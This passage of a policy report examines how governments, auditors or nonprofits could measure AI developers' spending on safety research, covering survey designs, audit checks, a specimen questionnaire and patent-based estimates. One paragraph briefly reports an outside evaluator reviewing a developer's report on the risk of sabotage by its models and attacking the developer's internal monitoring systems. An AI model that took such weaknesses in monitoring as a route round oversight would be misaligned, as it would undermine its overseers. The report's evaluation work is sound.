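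Companies get no reward for their answers to a confidential survey, so they have little reason to answer carefully. The OECD notes that people who fill in surveys often have little incentive to read the guidelines, and more than half of the official US estimate of AI research for 2022 came from imputation and reweighting. Confidential answers are therefore likely to contain careless mistakes that make figures too high or too low, while errors in published answers would mostly make the company look better.

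A serious argument for publishing named figures anyway is that other people can challenge them, whereas nobody outside a statistical office can correct a figure it keeps secret. If a developer announces that 14 percent of its research spending goes to safety, its own safety researchers may know that this is wrong, an auditor can ask for the records, and a rival can object to the way it classified a training run. When Finke published counts of safety papers, readers soon noticed that he had missed one of Anthropic's websites.

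This works only if the challengers have information and a reason to speak up. Staff may know about their own team but not the whole budget, and rivals that use the same generous rule have no reason to complain about it. The SEC had legal authority over Amazon's accounts but still did not get the figure it wanted.

Confidential figures can also be checked. British tax claims are confidential, yet random enquiries revealed how many were wrong. The small-company scheme was so unreliable because it combined a large reward with few detailed checks. A published safety share with no auditor would do the same, so checking the figures seems more important than publishing them.

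### Checks that would work for safety research

A statistical office or an auditor could use five kinds of evidence to check a developer's answers.

| Evidence | Errors it could reveal | Errors it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Project records | Projects that gained a safety aim after they began | Misleading aims written at the start |
| Staff lists | People counted twice, or moved to a safety team only on paper | What people actually worked on |
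| Compute logs | Runs that never took place or changed category later | The purpose of a run, and work that needs few chips |
| Tax claims | A research total that differs from the one given to the tax authority | How much of the total is for safety |
| Repeat interviews | Answers that depend on who gives them | Misunderstandings that everyone at the company shares |

**Project records** are the most useful of these, because only they show why the company did the work. Developers should already have them, since work has to be systematic to count as R&D. The OECD wants companies to keep records that separate eligible research from other activities in the same project. A reviewer could compare the written aim with what the team then did.

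Reviewers could not read everything, so they should copy HMRC and choose projects at random. Suppose a developer classes 400 projects as safety research and a reviewer examines 40 of them. If eight are not safety research, the best estimate is that the developer misclassified 20 percent, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. The reviewer should also examine every very expensive project, because one training run can cost more than all the other projects combined.

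The reviewer should draw a second sample from projects that the developer did not classify as safety research. Otherwise the check could only lower the safety share, and it would miss safety experiments that product teams ran without labelling them as safety research.

Compute logs work best if engineers label each job when they start it and the system records any later change. Reviewers could then see whether a company had relabeled 50 runs as safety research in the last week of the year. They can also check the logs against staff lists. A project with 30 full-time researchers and hardly any computing may be legitimate, but reviewers should ask about it.

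Comparing the survey with tax claims is useful because a developer can raise its safety share by reporting a small research total to the survey, but gets more tax relief by claiming a large one. The two totals will never match exactly. In 2019 to 2020, for example, about 5 percent of the spending behind British claims was on research overseas, which the survey treated differently. But a developer that claimed relief on $6 billion of research and reported $4 billion to the survey would need to explain the difference.

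In a repeat interview, the office could ask a research manager the same questions the finance department had answered, without showing the manager those answers. If finance reported a safety share of 9 percent and the manager estimated 5 percent, the office would know that the definition needed work, even if both had answered honestly. The interviewer would need to know both the Frascati rules and AI research, but the OECD warns that the units many statistical offices use to deal with multinationals often lack detailed knowledge of research statistics.

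## Four designs for a survey of AI safety research

A survey of AI safety research could take at least four forms. A statistical office could add a question to its national research survey, or run a separate confidential survey of the leading developers. An independent organisation could collect the figures by agreement with the companies. Or a government could require developers to report to an AI regulator, which would publish each company's figures.

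The delays in the last row are rough estimates, apart from the first, which is the recent record of the US survey.

| | Question in a national survey | Confidential count | Independent collector | Return to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Statistical office | Statistical office | Research nonprofit or audit firm | AI regulator |
| Power | Existing statistics law | Existing or new statistics law | Contract with each company | AI safety law |
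| Companies covered | Thousands that do AI research | 5 to 15 leading developers | Developers that agree | Developers above a legal threshold |
| What they report | Safety share of AI research | Money, staff, computing and grants | The same, plus project records | A few figures that an auditor can check |
| Who sees the answers | Sworn staff | Sworn staff and appointed experts | The collector, under a confidentiality agreement | The regulator, auditors and the public |
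| What the public gets | A national total | An industry total, range or average | Whatever the agreements allow | Figures for each company |
| Delay | 21 to 22 months | 6 to 9 months | 2 to 4 months | About 3 months |

### A question in a national survey

The United States already has most of what this design would need. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) asked companies what percentage of their domestic research was for AI. A follow-up question could ask what percentage of that AI research was mainly meant to understand, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The question would now have to go into the merged Annual Business Survey.

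The best reasons for this design are that it would be cheap and would reach companies that nobody would list as AI developers. Banks, carmakers and medical equipment makers may do a lot of research on making AI reliable, and the law already obliges them to answer official business research surveys.

The main problem is that errors in the two percentages would multiply. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on domestic research, 40 percent of that goes to AI, and 5 percent of the AI spending goes to safety. The correct figure for safety is $40 million. A coordinator who guessed 50 percent and 8 percent would report $80 million, although neither guess looks unreasonable.

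The US form's structure would also leave gaps. Companies give an AI percentage only for domestic research, so research at an American developer's London laboratory would not count. The form separates research a company pays for itself from research others pay for, with an AI percentage for each, so the follow-up question would have to appear twice to cover a firm that develops safety tests under contract. A company with less than $1 million of either kind of research skips the AI question for that kind, which would exclude some of the smallest safety organisations.

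The OECD thinks statistical offices don't need to ask often about the software content of research. That advice is sensible for software, but following it for AI safety research would make the figures very old. If an office asked every three years and published after 22 months, the latest figures available in late 2026 would be for some year from 2022 to 2024.

A question in a national survey therefore suits a government that wants to know how far safety research has spread through the economy, but it would reveal little about the few companies most people have in mind when they ask about safety research.

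### A confidential count of the leading developers

In this design, the statistical office would send a detailed questionnaire to every leading developer and interview the people who fill it in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends similar confidential reporting to government. The paper's headcount measure would separate teams such as trust and safety from those that train models, and would leave out staff who build products on existing models. The office could start with that breakdown and then ask about safety work in the other teams.

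Of the four designs, a confidential count would probably produce the most accurate figures. The same few statisticians would apply one definition to every company, and the companies would have little to gain from exaggerating.

Getting this accuracy would mean that the public learns nothing about any named developer, and perhaps only a range for the industry. The count would also leave out foreign parent companies.

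The office would need a rule for whom to include. It could, for example, survey every company that spends at least $1 billion a year on AI research or at least $20 million on AI safety research. The second threshold would bring in specialist safety organisations, which would also make the total easier to publish. A question in the national survey could help the office find them, so the first two designs work well together.

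### Collection by an independent organisation

A nonprofit or an audit firm could start sooner than a government, because it would need only the companies' consent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for information about models used in-house. Developers would publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators, or to trusted third parties under nondisclosure agreements.

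Two examples suggest that outsiders can get quite deep access to an AI developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic shared internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. But a developer might not be as open about its budgets and use of computing power.

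Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators is an example of this type of collection. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire is a weaker example, because companies can ignore it.

An independent collector's greatest advantage is that it can learn quickly. It could hire AI researchers, change a confusing question within weeks and try methods that a statistical office would take years to approve. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much AI tools speed up their work, and comparing the answers of safety teams with those of teams that train models. They consider such a survey highly feasible and not very sensitive. Unlike spending figures, it would show whether AI is helping one kind of research more than the other.

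The obvious weakness of this design is that companies can refuse to take part. Suppose five of nine developers take part and devote an average of 6 percent of their research to safety, while the other four devote 2 percent. The collector would publish an average of 6 percent, but the average for all nine is 4.2 percent. A company could also withdraw after a bad year. The collector also has a reason to be lenient with the companies, because it needs them to give it access again the next year.

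The contracts could reduce these problems by running for at least three years, letting the collector keep past figures if a company withdraws, and allowing it to publish the names of companies that refuse. Governments or foundations should pay for the work, because people could easily doubt a collector funded by developers' fees. No contract can provide the legal immunity that protects a company's copy of its census return, so a cautious developer might still tell a private collector less than it would tell the Census Bureau.

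### Public figures through an AI regulator

Some AI laws already require developers to report regularly to the authorities. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires them to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on each model that describe how it is used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. New York's RAISE Act is a third source of non-public reports to regulators.

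These are the closest existing channels for a public return, although none of the provisions that Charnock and colleagues describe covers spending on safety research. They note that the Californian law and the European code do not specify what developers should disclose about internal use, so they propose questions about, for example, the tasks that internal models perform, how long the models run without human direction, and what share of the computing power used to run models internally goes to internally deployed ones. Their sample questions do not cover safety spending either. But they include alignment and safety research among the tasks that define an internally deployed model, so a developer that logged computing by task would already have part of the spending figure.

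A legislature or regulator could add a line on safety to one of these reports. It should probably require very little information, such as the share of research computing used for projects mainly about safety over the past four quarters. An auditor could check that figure, whereas companies would have much more room for interpretation in reporting salaries, grants and how they divide mixed projects.

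Only this approach would let the public check a particular company's promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

However, publishing safety shares also gives developers a reason to relabel other research as safety research. If a developer relabelled as much as the Chinese manufacturers did to earn a tax cut, and published a safety share of 10 percent, its true share would be about 7.6 percent.

Publication could also influence rivals. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one developer disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal use, others would feel compelled to follow. Similarly, a low safety share at a leading company might persuade its competitors that they can cut theirs too. But Charnock and colleagues also expect some disclosures to make companies compete to look responsible. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger for safety research, and the answer may depend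 on whether customers and job applicants pay attention to the figures.

### Combining them

A government can use more than one of the four designs. An independent collector could test the questions on willing developers for a year, and a statistical office could then adopt the version that worked. Meanwhile, the regulator could publish the computing share for each company.

Running the last two designs together would help check the public figures. Suppose five developers publicly report using an average of 10 percent of their computing for safety, but their confidential answers to the same question average 6 percent. If the office could publish the confidential average without revealing any company's answer, readers would know that some of the public figures were too high. They would not know which ones, and the office could not tell the regulator, but the developers would know that such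 a gap might be made public.

### A specimen questionnaire

The questionnaire below is an illustration made for this report. It is modeled on the software question in the reference items by Galindo-Rueda and López-Bassols, in which a company reports how much of its research spending went to a particular kind of work. Notes and examples explain that only work that qualifies as research counts.

It opens with a short version of the definition in the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), the second chapter of the Frascati Manual:

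*Research is creative and systematic work to increase knowledge or to find new uses for it. AI safety research is research whose main aim is to understand, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Report for the whole company worldwide, for the calendar year. You may estimate, but mark every estimate.*

| Item | Question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total AI research | How much did your company spend on AI research that it performed itself? Include rented chips and depreciation on your own, but not the purchase price. How much of this was for training models that you have released or plan to release? | Every safety share needs the same total, and large training runs are the part that companies are most likely to treat differently. |
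| 2. Safety research by main purpose | How much of item 1 went to projects whose main aim was to prevent or reduce (a) loss of human control over AI, (b) misuse, or (c) unreliable or biased behaviour? Use the aim recorded when the company approved the project. | Readers disagree about what counts as safety and can add up the lines they accept. |
| 3. Mixed-purpose research | How much of item 1 went to other projects that had a written safety aim from the start? Do not repeat anything from item 2. | A separate line means that no company has to choose its own rule for dividing mixed work. |
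| 4. Staff | How many full-time equivalents worked on the research in items 1, 2 and 3? Do not count AI agents. | Computing costs can be so large that money alone hides where people spend their time. |
| 5. Computing | How many chip-hours did the research in items 1, 2 and 3 use, by type of chip? Include those that AI agents used. | An auditor can check this against logs, and it captures work that agents do. |
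| 6. Outside research | How much did you pay other organisations for AI safety research, (a) under contracts and (b) as grants with nothing in return? Leave this out of item 1. | A company may fund a lot of safety research that it does not perform. |
| 7. Safety work that is not research | How much did you spend on routine tests, running misuse filters, content moderation and compliance? Leave this out of item 1. | Companies need somewhere to report this work, or they may report it as research. |
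| 8. Changes | Which large projects have you moved into or out of items 2 and 3 since last year, and why? | A reviewer can then tell new research from relabelled research. |

Some of these items fill gaps in the US form. That form has no cost line for computing, so a developer's spending on chips would be split among lines such as leased equipment, depreciation and purchased services. The Census Bureau also removed its questions about activities with academia for 2024, which makes a separate item for outside grants more useful.

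Item 7 is the least conventional, because research surveys normally tell companies to leave such spending out. *Business Expenditure on Research and Development 2025*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, excludes routine testing, after-sales trouble-shooting and the enforcement of standards and regulation. Item 1 should follow the same rule. But suppose the 50 engineers in the earlier example, who moved from inventing classifiers to running them, cost $500,000 each. Items 1 and 2 would fall by $25 million and item 7 would rise by the same amount, so readers would be unlikely to mistake the change for a cut in safety work.

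A confidential count or an independent collector could include all eight items. A national survey has room for perhaps one question, a percentage based on item 2. A regulator that planned to publish the answers should begin with item 5.

### Estimating the figure without a survey

It would be much easier if existing statistics could supply the figure. The most ambitious attempt to measure AI spending this way is *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), from the OECD and the European Commission. It estimates that EU countries invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. It defines investment very broadly, including the pay of computing specialists, hardware, staff training and brands. Research accounts for about €33 billion, or 13 percent of the total.

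They used an indirect method because figures on individual companies' AI spending were not readily available. First they took each country's total spending on an item, such as research or computer hardware, mostly from official statistics. Then they multiplied it by an "AI intensity coefficient", an estimate of the share that concerns AI. The calculation for research is:

**AI research = all research spending × average of AI's share of patents and AI's share of publications**

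Across the EU countries, AI averaged 3.1 percent of patents and 14.0 percent of publications. For a country with these shares and €10 billion of research spending, averaging the two shares would give an estimate of €855 million for AI research. Using patents alone would give €310 million, and using publications alone would give €1.4 billion.

The method assumes that spending is distributed the same way as patents and papers, which Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Several countries have no AI patents, so the method assigns them no AI investment in the categories that depend on patents alone. In at least one country, AI patents amount to 133 percent of patents for information and communication technology, because the two groups are defined separately. Taken literally, this ratio would mean that the country spends more on AI hardware than on all hardware.

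Earlier results also show how much the estimates depend on the method. The Commission's AI Watch project, which also worked from national accounts, estimated that the EU invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020. The new estimate for 2023 is at least 16 times as high, and three years of growth can hardly explain the difference.

The framework gives a figure of about €90 billion for AI research spending in the United States in 2023, or roughly $97 billion at that year's average exchange rate. NCSES's survey gives $65 billion for businesses. The framework's figure is meant to include public research as well, so the two do not necessarily conflict, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this difference in coverage.

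Statisticians would need another coefficient, for safety's share of AI research, to isolate safety research. Patents are a poor source for it because the framework identifies AI patents by keywords and by technical classes, such as machine learning, and a patent on a training method may serve both safety and capability. Publications look more promising because ETO already counts papers on AI safety, but a coefficient based on papers would miss whatever companies keep secret, as Finke's count of developers' publications does.

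Suppose 5 of every 100 AI papers in a country are about safety, and the country spends $100 billion on AI research. The method would estimate safety spending at $5 billion. If companies then stopped publishing 50 of the other papers, safety's share would rise to 10 percent and the estimate to $10 billion, even if safety spending had not increased. The method also produces only national figures, so even with a perfect coefficient it could not estimate a particular developer's spending.

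Further work is under way, but it does not seem to cover safety. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* lists extensions that include newer years, more countries, better coefficients and more detail by sector. The European Commission (2026) reports that it is still working with the OECD to monitor AI policies and investments.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts should improve official figures on AI investment by giving AI systems their own line within computer software. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030. These estimates probably won't separate safety either, because the new line groups assets by type rather than purpose. An interpretability study that produces knowledge but no new AI system might not appear in that line.
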